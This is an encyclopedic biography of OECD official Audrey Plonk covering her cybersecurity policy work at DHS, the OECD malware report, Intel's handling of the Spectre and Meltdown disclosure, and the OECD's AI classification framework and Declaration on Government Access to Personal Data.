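# Audrey Plonk: A Career from Cybersecurity Policy to OECD Deputy Director for Science, Technology and Innovation

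## Homeland Security and the OECD malware report, 2003 to 2008

Audrey Plonk is an American policy official who oversees digital and AI policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body where mostly rich democracies compare policies and agree standards. The OECD's *Audrey Plonk*, a profile on its AI policy website, lists her as one of two Deputy Directors of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (the STI Directorate). The ITU's *Audrey Plonk* (2026), a listing by the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also listed her as Deputy Director in July 2026. She first worked in the directorate for little more than a year, on computer security, then spent more than ten years at the chipmaker Intel before returning in 2019.

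### How the OECD works

Governments run the OECD through committees of delegates from member countries. The committees hand detailed work to smaller working parties, and a permanent staff called the Secretariat does the research, drafting and organising. When Plonk first dealt with the OECD, computer security belonged to the Working Party on Information Security and Privacy, which answered to the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. The OECD now has a Working Party on Digital Security under a Digital Policy Committee, but the arrangement is much the same.

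A staff member or hired consultant usually writes the first draft of a report. The working party discusses it, the parent committee agrees to release it, and the OECD publishes it under the responsibility of its Secretary-General. Government delegates have had a chance to object by then, so it is risky to read the report as the drafter's personal opinion. Working papers differ in that individual authors sign them and take sole responsibility for their contents.

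The Council sits above the committees and adopts the OECD's formal standards. Its Decisions legally bind all members except those that abstain. Its Recommendations are not legally binding, but according to notes attached to the *Recommendation of the Council on the Protection of Critical Information Infrastructures* (2008), they carry "great moral force" and the OECD expects governments to do their utmost to implement them. A government that does not intend to do so usually abstains, though no rule requires it to. Declarations, which ministers tend to adopt at large meetings, set out general principles or long-term goals and are not legally binding either.

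### From Washington to Paris

Plonk took a bachelor's degree in international affairs at George Washington University, with a focus on the European Union and minors in French and dance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, she told students at Duke University that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shaped her career. Ana DeCesare, a student who wrote up the talk, does not explain how, but the link is clear enough, since Plonk's first work in cybersecurity policy was for the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in response to the attacks.

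The fullest account of those years is the Computer History Museum's *Audrey Plonk*, a biography from her time at Intel. The museum calls her a consultant to the department's National Cyber Security Division from 2003 to 2006. Looser descriptions, such as DeCesare's "government work", could suggest a civil service post. Plonk began with research, technical standards and software assurance (giving buyers good reason to trust that a program works as it should and has no dangerous hidden flaws). She then spent most of her time on the division's international side, working with multilateral and regional organisations and directly with individual countries.

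In *Furthering Intel's Security First Pledge with Cybersecurity Public Policy*, a blog post she wrote for Intel fifteen years into her career, Plonk recalled that officials and companies in 2003 worried about flaws in operating systems and about distributed denial of service attacks. In such an attack, the attacker uses many computers at once to flood a website or network with traffic until it stops responding.

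Plonk's international work took her to the OECD as a US delegate, and there she worked closely with the Working Party on Information Security and Privacy. She could serve as a delegate while a consultant because governments choose their own delegations. According to the Computer History Museum, she moved to Paris at the end of 2006 for a job in the OECD Secretariat, supporting the same working party on security. *Audrey Plonk*, her official OECD biography, and her own blog post both put this first period in 2007, a difference of probably a few weeks. In the Secretariat she drafted for all the governments in the working party, rather than speaking for one.

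### Protecting critical information infrastructure

One of her subjects was critical information infrastructure, meaning computer systems and networks whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or government. The OECD first asked a few governments what they were doing to protect it, and its *Development of Policies for Protection of Critical Information Infrastructures* (2007) covered Canada, Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2007, a report by Mansfield (2007) merged and replaced that study and a later one, and added Australia, Japan and the Netherlands.

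Each of the seven governments answered a questionnaire of five questions on its security strategy and agencies, its definition of critical information infrastructure, its role in managing the risks, its ways of sharing information, and the difficulties it met across borders. Mansfield then compared the answers with the OECD's 2002 security guidelines and with general good practice.

The governments agreed on aims but used different terms. Japan had no term for "critical information infrastructure", and Korea was the only one of the seven to refer to it explicitly, in a 2001 law. The United States distinguished the protection of critical systems from "cybersecurity", which there covered every kind of incident for every kind of user. Mansfield therefore suggested a loose common understanding instead of a formal definition. It would include one or more of information systems that support other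 critical infrastructure, systems that support essential government business, and systems essential to the national economy. He also found no common method for assessing vulnerabilities. A more basic obstacle to cross-border co-operation was that officials had trouble identifying their counterparts in other countries.

Much of this went into the Recommendation that the Council adopted on 30 April 2008. It repeats Mansfield's three-part list almost word for word and adds the formal definition he had avoided. To address the trouble with finding counterparts, the Council recommended that governments make information available about which agencies do what. At home, governments should set clear objectives at the highest level, name the responsible bodies, assess risks, build an incident response team, and work with the private companies that own or operate many of the systems. Across borders,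 they should share knowledge and develop a common understanding of widespread threats, including malicious software.

The text is cautious. It sets no deadlines for governments and no minimum level of protection, and one of its more concrete requests, to make the components of these systems more secure, applies only "where appropriate". A government could follow it in good faith and change little. However, the seven countries in the study could not agree on what to call what they were protecting, and a stricter standard would first have required an agreed term.

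The Council replaced the Recommendation in December 2019 with one on the digital security of critical activities. The review that led to the update, the OECD's *Policies for the protection of critical information infrastructure*, cited more frequent and more severe attacks, as well as state-sponsored sabotage and espionage.

The evidence that Plonk co-wrote the comparative studies and the Recommendation comes from her Computer History Museum biography. The foreword to the merged report names only Mansfield, a consultant, and Anne Carblanc of the Secretariat, who supervised him. Both accounts could be true, since Plonk may have worked on the earlier studies, or on parts of the merged report without a credit. The foreword to the booklet edition of the Recommendation, OECD (2008), credits the committee and its working party but no individuals.

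### The malware report

Her part in the other large project of the period, the report *Malicious Software (Malware): A Security Threat to the Internet Economy*, is much better documented. The report came out shortly before OECD ministers met in Seoul on 17 and 18 June 2008 to discuss the future of the internet economy, and served as a background report for that meeting. Malware is software put into a computer system to harm it or other systems, or to use it against its owner's wishes.

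The OECD's working party produced the report jointly with the telecommunications working group of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Plonk was the Secretariat's liaison to that group. In 2007 she also ran an open forum on malware at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-sponsored gathering of governments, companies and campaigners. The Computer History Museum calls her the report's "primary author" in its biography, but according to the foreword, she and Carblanc drafted it with help from a group of experts.

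Much of the 106-page report explains how malware works and who profits from it. The explanation centres on botnets, networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely without the owners' knowledge. A criminal might send out junk email carrying malware. When recipients open it, their computers join the network and send more junk email, which infects more machines. The operator can also use the network to attack a company's website and demand money to stop. IT World Canada's *OECD calls for global anti-malware partnership* quotes the drafters as saying that the business kept growing because criminals' costs were falling. Harvesting email addresses was cheap, others sold spamming as a service, and an operator whose internet provider cut off service could move to another.

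The OECD malware report called this a "multi-million dollar criminal industry". Plonk later wrote in her Intel post that hackers in 2007 were "primarily hobbyists", which is hard to reconcile with the report she was drafting around that time. The report is the more reliable source because it dates from the period and governments reviewed it.

The malware report concluded that defenders were less coordinated than attackers. Police forces, internet providers, security companies and government response teams each dealt with the part of the problem they could see, which the report called "a fragmented local response to a global threat". It cited figures from the security company Sophos showing that China hosted 53.9 per cent of the malicious websites Sophos had observed, and the United States 27.2 per cent. A victim in Canada or France would therefore usually be dealing with a machine beyond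 the reach of the local police.

The report also acknowledged that nobody knew how big the problem was. Organisations counted malware in different ways and under different names, and none had a view of the whole. The report said that 59 million users in the United States had malware on their computers, but the OECD published a correction to that figure on 9 June 2008, about a week before the ministers met. On 31 July, FutureFive Australia's *Malware fight is failing report* (2008) still reported that 59 million American personal computers, around one in four, were infected.

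### Why an infected computer stays infected

The report's discussion of incentives draws on a companion study, *Economics of Malware*, by two economists, van Eeten and Bauer (2008). The Internet Governance Project, a research group with which van Eeten had ties, noted at the time that the ministerial report referred to the study extensively. Van Eeten and Bauer asked why legitimate businesses and ordinary users so often behave in ways that let malware spread, even though none of them want it. Part of their answer was externalities, the costs that one person's decision imposes on others who had no say in it.

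The owner of a family computer that has joined a botnet may have little reason to clean it, as an example with invented figures shows. Cleaning the computer would cost the owner 100 dollars in time and software, while the infection slows it a little, which costs the owner 20 dollars in inconvenience. The computer also sends junk email and takes part in attacks, which cost other people 500 dollars. Cleaning it would therefore save society 520 dollars, but the owner would save only 20, so a sensible owner would leave it alone even after noticing the infection. Van Eeten and Bauer found that home users and small firms were a key source of such costs to other people.

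Telling people to be more careful does little to change that. A spokesman for the Canadian telephone company Telus made a similar point to IT World Canada, saying that the company sold wireless equipment with its protection switched on but some customers switched it off.

Internet providers' incentives are more mixed. A provider that contacts infected customers pays for doing so, while much of the benefit goes to strangers on other networks. Yet providers also have some reason to act, because they lose business and reputation when they become associated with suspicious traffic. The drafters wrote of "mixed incentives, some working to enhance and some to reduce security", in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Report claims IT underestimates scope of malware*. The economists' evidence was qualitative, so it could identify these pressures and their direction but not their size, which limited its use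 to ministers deciding how much to spend. OECD staff nevertheless later pursued the argument about providers in *Proactive Policy Measures by Internet Service Providers against Botnets*, which examined schemes in several countries under which providers tell customers that their computers are infected and encourage them to fix the problem.

### The proposed partnership

The report proposed an "Anti-Malware Partnership" of governments, businesses and technical experts to raise awareness, improve laws and policing, measure malware better, deal with flaws in software, and look for economic incentives that favoured security. Internet providers and the companies that register domain names would write common codes of practice. Governments would insist on more secure software when they bought it. They would also ratify the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty meant to bring national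 laws into line, which 22 OECD countries had signed since 2001 but only eight had ratified.

Telus and Bell Canada both welcomed the idea of collective action, but the trade press was less enthusiastic. IT World Canada's reporter thought much of the report "old hat" to people in the industry. Bicheno (2008), in *Joint OECD-APEC report on malware*, found nothing startling in it and referred readers to his publication's views on the "essential futility" of such exercises. He conceded that it was a handy summary for ministers who knew nothing about the subject, and they were the intended readers. A more serious objection is that the drafters had just explained why providers and users lack reasons to act, and a voluntary partnership does not by itself give them any. Procurement rules and ratified treaties might, but those were up to individual governments.

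The ministers adopted a declaration in Seoul, which the OECD keeps among its legal instruments. They undertook to reduce malicious activity online through stronger national and international co-operation, and to protect critical information infrastructure. A month later, in a presentation in Brisbane, the OECD (2008) reported that it and the APEC group were still "exploring options" for an anti-malware collaboration framework. APEC TEL (2008), the telecommunications group's presentation, also listed malware as an area of co-operation with the OECD. The material on malware and its economics appeared as a book in 2009, the OECD's *Computer Viruses and Other Malicious Software*, which the publisher described as "a first step".

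No standing body called the Anti-Malware Partnership appears to have followed. The nearest later effort was a joint report on online threats, published in 2012 by M3AAWG, an industry group, and the London Action Plan, a network of anti-spam enforcers. It came after a Canadian delegate suggested that the OECD's older advice on spam needed a successor, and the Secretariat of the OECD's consumer policy committee reviewed the outline. According to M3AAWG's history of the project, the report grew out of that work on spam, so it can hardly be counted as carrying out the 2008 proposal.

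Plonk had left Paris before most of this happened. She returned to the United States in early 2008 and worked as an independent consultant to the Information Technology Association of America, a technology trade group, filling in for its vice president of information security and global public policy. The job lasted a few months at most, and she joined Intel in September 2008.

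## Security policy at Intel, 2008 to 2019

David Hoffman, then at Intel and later a professor at Duke, interviewed Plonk for the job. She asked him, "Are you going to make me go to law school?" and he replied, "Only if you would like to go to law school." They retold the exchange in the talk to Duke students that DeCesare wrote up. Plonk told the students that people come to technology policy from public policy, law and engineering, and Hoffman added that the best work comes from mixing these backgrounds.

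Plonk's first title, in September 2008, was Global Security and Internet Policy Specialist, according to the Computer History Museum. An undated speaker page from the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry conference, lists her as Director, Global Security Policy, with 13 years of experience. If that count begins with her start in 2003, the page dates from about 2016. She signed an April 2018 Intel blog post as Senior Director, Public Policy, in the company's Product Assurance and Security Group. Her International Association of Privacy Professionals biography, written after she left Intel, adds the title Senior Director, Global Security Policy, and places her in Santa Clara, California. DeCesare calls her Intel's senior director of cybersecurity policy "for a decade", which can't be quite right because she started as a specialist.

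### What the policy team did

Intel sells much the same processors worldwide, so a security law in one large market can force it to change a product or keep it from selling there. A corporate policy team follows proposed laws and standards, works out with engineers and lawyers what the company could accept, and argues for that position with officials. It also tells product teams what governments are likely to require. From the start, Plonk led Intel's policy work on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and encryption, and helped build security and privacy into product development. She also covered internet governance, the question of who sets the internet's rules and technical standards.

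Companies often do this kind of lobbying through trade associations. Plonk chaired the cybersecurity committee of the Information Technology Industry Council and a similar subcommittee at the Trans-Atlantic Business Council. According to her biography at the privacy association, she also testified to Congress several times, but it gives no dates or subjects. Outside Intel, she joined the board of The Privacy Projects, a charity that funded research into neglected areas of privacy practice and law, in 2009 and later chaired it.

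Intel's policy statement *Cybersecurity* gives an idea of what such a team argues for. Intel wanted rules to be "risk-based" and "design-neutral", meaning that governments should concentrate on the most serious dangers and leave the engineering to companies. It also wanted legal protection for businesses that share information about threats with governments. These were the company's positions, not necessarily Plonk's private views.

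She also specialised in Chinese cybersecurity policy and advised Intel's business and product teams on their China strategy. Intel's *Cybersecurity Policy* argues that buyers should judge a product by how a company made it rather than where. Intel opposed laws that would shut companies out of a market because of their home country. It had an interest in doing so, since if Congress could exclude a supplier for being Chinese, Beijing could do the same to an American chipmaker. The worry about retaliation is reasonable, but the general principle is harder to defend, because a government may be able to force a company based in its territory to help with spying, and a factory inspection would not reveal that.

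Plonk later led a global team of policy experts on connectivity, data, artificial intelligence and autonomous driving, according to the conference profile *Ms Audrey Plonk*. These subjects overlap in a self-driving car, which collects data about the people and streets around it, sends some of that data over a network, and relies on software to make decisions that could kill someone. Her biographies list these subjects but not the positions she took on them.

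### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor often has to wait for data before it can tell which instruction comes next. To save time, it guesses and keeps working, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Processors also keep recently used data in a cache, a small store that they can read much faster than main memory. In 2017, researchers found that the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which an attacker can use to read other people's secrets.

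Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers, explained the attack at a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*:

1. The attacker manipulates the processor into speculatively running part of the victim's program, so that it reads a secret value.
2. The processor uses that value to work out the address for a second read, which brings the contents of that address into the cache.
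3. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but the cache stays as it was.
4. The attacker reads every address that the secret could have produced, and times each one. The fast one gives the secret away.

Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 255. The attacker times 256 reads, one for each possible number. If the read for 83 is fast and the rest are slow, the secret is 83. Repeating this can recover a password or encryption key piece by piece.

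The researchers named two variants of this kind of attack Spectre and a third Meltdown. Pressman (2018), in *How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns*, reported that the danger was greatest for cloud servers, where different customers' programs share a processor, and for web browsers, which run code from the sites people visit. But the attacks were difficult to carry out, and when the flaws became public, nobody was known to have used them.

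Developers can usually fix a software flaw by replacing the faulty code, which is more or less how they fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, in 2014. Spectre was different because, as Kocher pointed out, speculative execution was working as designed. A full repair meant designing new processors and waiting for people to replace the old ones. Kocher thought manufacturers could take up to 30 years to stop making vulnerable designs altogether, since older chips remain in use in industrial and household equipment.

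In the meantime, Intel could change some of a processor's behaviour by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions that control how it works. But Intel mostly sells components and has no direct way to reach the people who use them, so computer makers had to test the microcode on their own models and pass it on. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple also changed their operating systems. Some parts of a chip cannot be patched. In the National Academies' *Hardware and Software Engineering Assumptions at Risk* (2019), Ernie Brickell, who once ran a security review team at Intel, gave the example of the hardware that checks whether a patch is valid.

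The first patches caused new problems. One Intel patch made some computers freeze or restart, and the company temporarily withdrew it. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, called Intel's work "pure garbage". An early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 was worse, because it accidentally let any user take complete control of the computer. By mid-March 2018, Intel had issued working patches for every processor it had made in the previous five years, though they slowed the processors somewhat.

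### Who knew, and when

The companies handled the flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of first telling those who can fix a security flaw, then telling the public once a fix is ready. A good fix for a hardware flaw needs the help of many companies, but each additional company told increases the risk of a leak.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported these to Intel in June 2017. The team normally gives a company 90 days before publishing a flaw. Intel (2018) explained in a letter to leaders of a House of Representatives committee that Google had extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 because so many companies had to co-ordinate their work. News of the flaws leaked, and Google published on 3 January, six days early.

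The United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), part of the Department of Homeland Security, learned of the flaws from the public announcement that day. Intel spoke to US-CERT on 3 January and again on 5 January. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped companies disclose flaws for about 30 years, also learned from the announcement.

Plonk wrote in her 2018 post that she had been "intimately involved from day one" in Intel's response. She didn't explain her role or say whether "day one" meant June 2017 or January 2018. Greg Pearson, a senior vice president, signed the letter to Congress. No known source says that Plonk helped decide whom Intel would tell, so it would be unfair to credit or blame her for that decision.

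### The argument over the delay

The Senate commerce committee held a hearing on the disclosure of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws on 11 July 2018. Senators had read reports that Intel told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government, and they worried that foreign governments might learn of such flaws first. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* quotes Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as calling the delay "troubling". She wanted Congress to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to notify Homeland Security promptly. John Thune, the Republican chairman, said that not telling the government for months "suggests we need a different approach", though he hoped companies would change without a law. Joyce Kim of the chip designer Arm testified that her company had told some customers within ten days of learning about the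 flaws.

ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* quotes a spokeswoman who defended Intel by saying that the company and its partners had followed disclosure guidelines "supported by US-CERT". In its letter, Intel argued that it had told only those who could help, that nobody appeared to have exploited the flaws, and that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the fixes. It had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It also thought the risk to power stations and similar facilities was low, because most industrial control computers don't run unfamiliar software.

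Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center was well placed to judge this, since his team had written one of the guides that Intel cited. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the senators that the process had been "reasonably successful" and that the companies had followed current practice. But he thought they had put too much emphasis on preventing leaks and could have told the US government sooner. Existing guidance already allowed for that. He knew of no leak that US-CERT or its sister teams in the department had ever caused.

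That verdict seems fair to me, and it means Intel's defence was true but incomplete. The guidelines let the company choose whether to tell the government in advance. Intel was probably right that officials could not have speeded up the patches, but they could have prepared advice for hospitals and electricity companies instead of spending the first days of January trying to understand the problem. Manion also said that other organisations, caught by surprise, diverted attention from more pressing security problems.

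The companies' better argument was about fairness. Intel sells to customers in many countries, and if it tells the US government about an unpatched flaw, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't also tell the British, German or Chinese government. Some of those governments might use the flaw for spying. Microsoft runs a programme that gives approved governments five days' advance notice, but Spectre and Meltdown became public six days ahead of schedule, before that notice was due.

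Thune and Greg Walden, his counterpart in the House, then wrote to the CERT Coordination Center. Their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), focused on companies that need "timely notice" because they must test patches at length before installing them. Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*, a law firm's account of the hearing, called a disclosure law "far from imminent" but warned companies that officials now expected to hear from them about major flaws.

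### Plonk's post and the hardware project

Plonk published her post in April 2018, three months before the hearing. By then she worked in the Product Assurance and Security Group, which Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, had created in response to the flaws. She wrote that she was turning back to public policy now that the main Spectre patches were out.

Much of the post describes how threats had changed since 2003. She cited the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which forced the country to restrict internet traffic from abroad, as an early sign of this change. By 2018, governments and criminal syndicates had built up much larger arsenals, and reports of flaws in hardware as well as software had become common. The summary is sensible, but it is Intel's account of itself. She wrote that the company's "security policy leadership has remained steady" throughout, and did not mention the faulty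 patches or the complaints about US-CERT.

Plonk noted that governments were again asking for access to encrypted communications. She responded by quoting a 2002 speech by Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel executive: "Intel strongly opposes secret 'back doors' in encrypted products". A back door is a deliberate weakness that lets someone other than the sender and recipient read a message. The usual objection is that criminals and foreign spies may find it too. Plonk presented the quotation as an example of Intel's leadership and did not develop the argument herself. Because Gelsinger specified "secret" back doors, his sentence doesn't quite cover access that a government demands openly, through a published law. An official could learn Intel's general position from the post, but not its view of any particular proposal.

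In the post, Plonk reported that Intel had asked the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group, to bring technology companies together and study how they should disclose hardware flaws. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, would lead the work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2018) announced the project on 12 April without mentioning Intel, so Plonk's post is the main evidence of where the idea came from.

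Plonk and Schwartz discussed the same problem in public that October, at the workshop where Kocher explained Spectre. The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* lists them on a panel about disclosure and national security, with Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Paul Waller of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Plonk was also a member of the Forum on Cyber Resilience, which hosted the event, as the membership list in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019) shows.

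The project's result was the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure*, a report that draws on data up to February 2019. The Center looked through a US government database and estimated that about one in ten recorded flaws involved hardware. It made six recommendations:

- Treat the safety of users as the main goal of disclosure.
- Tell only the people needed to develop, test and deliver a fix.
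- Get patches out faster through closer work between hardware and software companies.
- Enforce secrecy agreements, with consequences for partners who break them.
- Teach policymakers how disclosure works.
- Persuade more users to install the patches.

The Center took a position close to Intel's on the question that had angered the senators. It concluded that governments "should not routinely receive predisclosure vulnerability information" because they seldom help to make the fix, might turn the flaw into a weapon, and would each want whatever the others got. It did advise companies to decide in advance whether and when they would involve governments, which went further than Intel's letter. But Manion had already argued that governments should know early so that they could prepare for the announcement, and a rule that informs only those who can help with the fix does not allow for that.

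## Head of the OECD's digital economy division, 2019 to 2023

Plonk returned to Paris in 2019 to head the Digital Economy Policy Division, the part of the STI Directorate that served the OECD's digital and consumer policy committees. Her official OECD biography gives the year but not the month, and an event biography that calls her "recently appointed" is undated. It is therefore unclear whether she had arrived when the OECD Council adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. Her biographies list other achievements but don't credit her with the principles, so there is no good reason to think she drafted them.

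The OECD biography describes the job as "leading two OECD committees and six working parties", which is a little misleading because national delegates chair the committees. Her privacy association biography more accurately describes her as responsible for "implementing the programme of work" of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy and the Committee for Consumer Policy. Governments agree on that programme, and the division's staff carry it out. The division's head can influence what delegates see and which compromises they consider, but the delegates can reject anything she sends them.

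Plonk described some of this work in her July 2020 talk to Duke students. According to DeCesare, she covered subjects from contact tracing during the pandemic to data localisation (laws that require companies to keep data inside a country). DeCesare also mentions an OECD index of quality of life and work "investigating the Christchurch massacre", the 2019 shootings at two mosques in New Zealand. The OECD doesn't investigate crimes, so Plonk was presumably talking about its work on terrorist content online. DeCesare took from the talk that policy should benefit a whole community and not just raise GDP.

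### Classifying AI systems

Governments that want rules for "AI" have to deal with film recommendations, credit scoring and medical diagnosis under one name. The OECD's Network of Experts on AI, which lists Plonk as a member, developed a framework to help officials tell such systems apart and see which policy questions each one raises. The OECD's AI policy website includes among her videos a 90-minute session from February 2021, in which speakers tried out a draft on real systems and asked for comments. The draft had four dimensions. The final version, published in 2022, split the first of them, context, into two:

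- **People and planet:** who uses the system, whom it affects, and whether they can opt out.
- **Economic context:** the industry, the purpose, and how widely an organisation uses the system.
- **Data and input:** where the data comes from and whether it is about identifiable people.
- **AI model:** how the system works, for example whether it learns from data or follows rules that people wrote.
- **Task and output:** what the system does, such as recognising or predicting, and how far it acts without a human.

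Suppose a phone and a police camera use the same face recognition model. The phone checks whether its owner is holding it, while the camera searches a crowd of people who never agreed to be scanned. Because the model is the same, an official needs the framework's other dimensions to tell the two systems apart. The framework doesn't score how dangerous a system is, so a government still has to decide what to do about each kind.

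### The dispute over access to data

The largest negotiation of Plonk's time as head of division concerned what governments may do with personal data that companies hold. The OECD's privacy guidelines, which date from 1980, allow exceptions for national security and law enforcement. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency collected, and those exceptions began to cause trouble for ordinary business.

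A European company that stores customer records with an American cloud provider has to consider that US agencies may obtain them. In 2015, and again in July 2020, the European Union's highest court ruled that US surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. Each time, it struck down an agreement that companies relied on to send data across the Atlantic. More than 5,000 companies had used the second agreement, Privacy Shield. Businesses feared that data transfers would stop, or that more governments would require data to be kept within their borders.

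Japan proposed an initiative on "data free flow with trust" when it chaired the G20 in 2019. The OECD's digital committee made government access to data a priority in late 2020 and set up an informal drafting group. *Towards OECD Principles for Government Access to Data* (Christakis, Propp and Swire, 2021) draws on internal documents and interviews to describe how the group worked. Representatives of 23 countries and the European Union took part at first, some of them from police and intelligence agencies. The Secretariat and two outside experts, Thorsten Wetzling of Germany and Alex Joel of the United States, assisted them. By mid-2021 the group had nearly agreed on seven principles for compelled access, in which an agency orders a company to hand over data, for example with a warrant.

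It had not agreed about direct access, in which an agency takes the data itself by hacking or tapping a cable, usually without the company's knowledge. Newman, Clark and Swift (2022), in *Principles on government access to personal data to be agreed*, reported that the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted to cover only compelled access, while the EU, several of its members and South Korea wanted to cover every method. Democracies could agree quickly on court orders, but a text that ignored hacking might suggest that agencies faced no limits when they took data without asking.

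The Secretariat offered the committee three options: finish the principles on compelled access and study the other methods later, write one set of principles for everything, or suspend the work until the next budget. On 8 July 2021 the committee failed to agree on any of these and set aside the nearly finished text. Delegates agreed on 1 December to start again in 2022, though they still hadn't settled which kind of access to deal with first. Plonk ran the staff who served the committee, who could suggest a compromise that only the governments could accept. *CPDP*, a notice of a later conference panel from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, lists her among experts who "participated closely in the OECD process".

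### The seven principles

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022) on 14 December 2022, after 18 meetings of a drafting group that had grown to include experts from 33 countries. It was the first agreement between governments on the subject. The ministers declared that seven principles reflected their countries' existing laws and practices:

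1. **Legal basis:** Binding law regulates access and sets out its purposes, conditions and limits.
2. **Legitimate aims:** Governments seek data only for specified, legitimate aims, and not excessively. They don't use access to suppress dissent, or to disadvantage people solely because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.
3. **Approvals:** The law lays down who must approve access beforehand. More intrusive access needs stricter approval, which may mean a judge, and the law defines any exceptions for emergencies.
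4. **Data handling:** Only authorised staff handle the data. They keep it secure, and for no longer than the law allows.
5. **Transparency:** The public can read the general rules, oversight bodies publish reports, and companies may release total figures on the requests they receive.
6. **Oversight:** Bodies such as courts and parliamentary committees can investigate agencies, audit them and deal with violations.
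7. **Redress:** People can seek a remedy for violations, such as deletion of the data or, in some cases, compensation. The government may refuse to tell them whether it looked at their data.

The negotiators compromised on several phrases. European courts consider whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate, while American law more often requires it to be reasonable, so the second principle includes all three words. The sixth calls for "impartial" oversight. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, had wanted "independent" oversight, a standard that is harder for an office inside the agency concerned to meet.

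The United States also wanted members to promise not to restrict data flows to any other member that followed the principles. Propp (2023) explained in *Gentlemen's Rules for Reading Each Other's Mail* that the EU resisted because the promise would in effect have obliged it to approve transfers to the United States. The ministers agreed only that countries with rules on transfers would count another country's effective use of the principles as "a positive contribution".

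### What the Declaration leaves out

The principles apply when a government obtains data within its own territory, and when its law lets it order a company to provide data from abroad. They therefore cover an American warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, but they don't seem to cover an American intelligence agency secretly tapping a cable in another country. Propp concluded that they leave out overseas spying under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order behind much of what Snowden revealed. The European court had considered that order when it struck down Privacy Shield, so the Declaration omits part of what caused the dispute.

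The ministers also postponed a decision on data that agencies buy, find in public sources or receive voluntarily from companies, noting only that outside groups had called for more work on it. This is a large omission, because an agency that needs a warrant to get records of someone's movements from a phone company may be able to buy similar information from a data broker.

Even where the principles apply, governments interpret them "subject to national legal frameworks" and may apply them differently. The Declaration isn't legally binding either. Eurojust, the EU's agency for co-operation between prosecutors, advised governments to respect the principles and consider adding them to national law "if needed". But the ministers had just declared that their laws already reflected the principles, so a government has little reason to think it needs to change anything.

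### Criticism and replies

The angriest response came from CSISAC (2022), which represents civil society groups at the OECD. On the day of adoption, it complained that the committee had excluded it from the process after one meeting in 2021, apart from a briefing in the summer of 2022. Its members had seen an unfinished draft that worried them, and first saw the final text when the OECD published it. They called this "a dangerous precedent". The International Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, praised two years of "multistakeholder discussions" in *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* (2022).

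Propp thought the Secretariat had probably restricted the text for fear of leaks. That is a reasonable explanation for closing the negotiations, and CSISAC accepted that talks with intelligence officials were sensitive. But it explains less well why nobody showed CSISAC the agreed text in confidence before publication. This complaint concerns Plonk's responsibilities more directly than the disputes over wording do, because her staff handled the documents. However, no published account identifies who decided to exclude CSISAC, and the governments may have insisted on it.

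Other critics questioned how much the Declaration achieved. Propp noted that one could read it as self-congratulatory, with democracies assuring the world that they already behaved well. He still considered it notable that security agencies had agreed to describe their safeguards in public. He suggested that the OECD follow up with a full record of each member's laws, which would let outsiders check the claim of good behavior.

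Plonk defended the project at a privacy conference in Washington in April 2023. She said that the older privacy guidelines had given countries a solid basis for their laws but contained "a carve out effectively for law enforcement and national security", and that the lack of common principles in those areas was a growing problem for data flows between democracies. IAPP (2023), the privacy association's report on the conference, also quotes Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner, who praised the OECD's work but objected that "the OECD declaration is not mandatory" and wanted a binding agreement, starting with the G7. Christian Wiese Svanberg, a lawyer for Denmark's defence intelligence service, called the Declaration a great starting point because national security and law enforcement experts from both sides of the Atlantic had been involved.

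Plonk was right about the gap, but Denham's objection is hard to answer if the aim is to keep data moving. A European judge deciding whether American safeguards are adequate must apply EU law, and Propp expected the court to give the Declaration no formal weight. The Declaration's influence is likely to be political, though Newman and colleagues pointed out that companies can also cite it when they assess the risks of sending data abroad.

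That same week, Plonk spoke to about 20 guests of the Meridian center, a Washington organisation that brings diplomats and companies together. Meridian's *Tech Envoy Series with Ms. Audrey Plonk* (2023) gives her topic as using the OECD to promote digital transformation and international co-operation, but doesn't quote her.

### The ministerial meeting in Gran Canaria

Ministers adopted the Declaration in Gran Canaria, Spain, at the digital committee's first ministerial meeting since 2016. According to her OECD biography, Plonk organised the meeting. Spain's Nadia Calviño chaired the two-day event, which included 13 parallel sessions on subjects from broadband to children's safety online.

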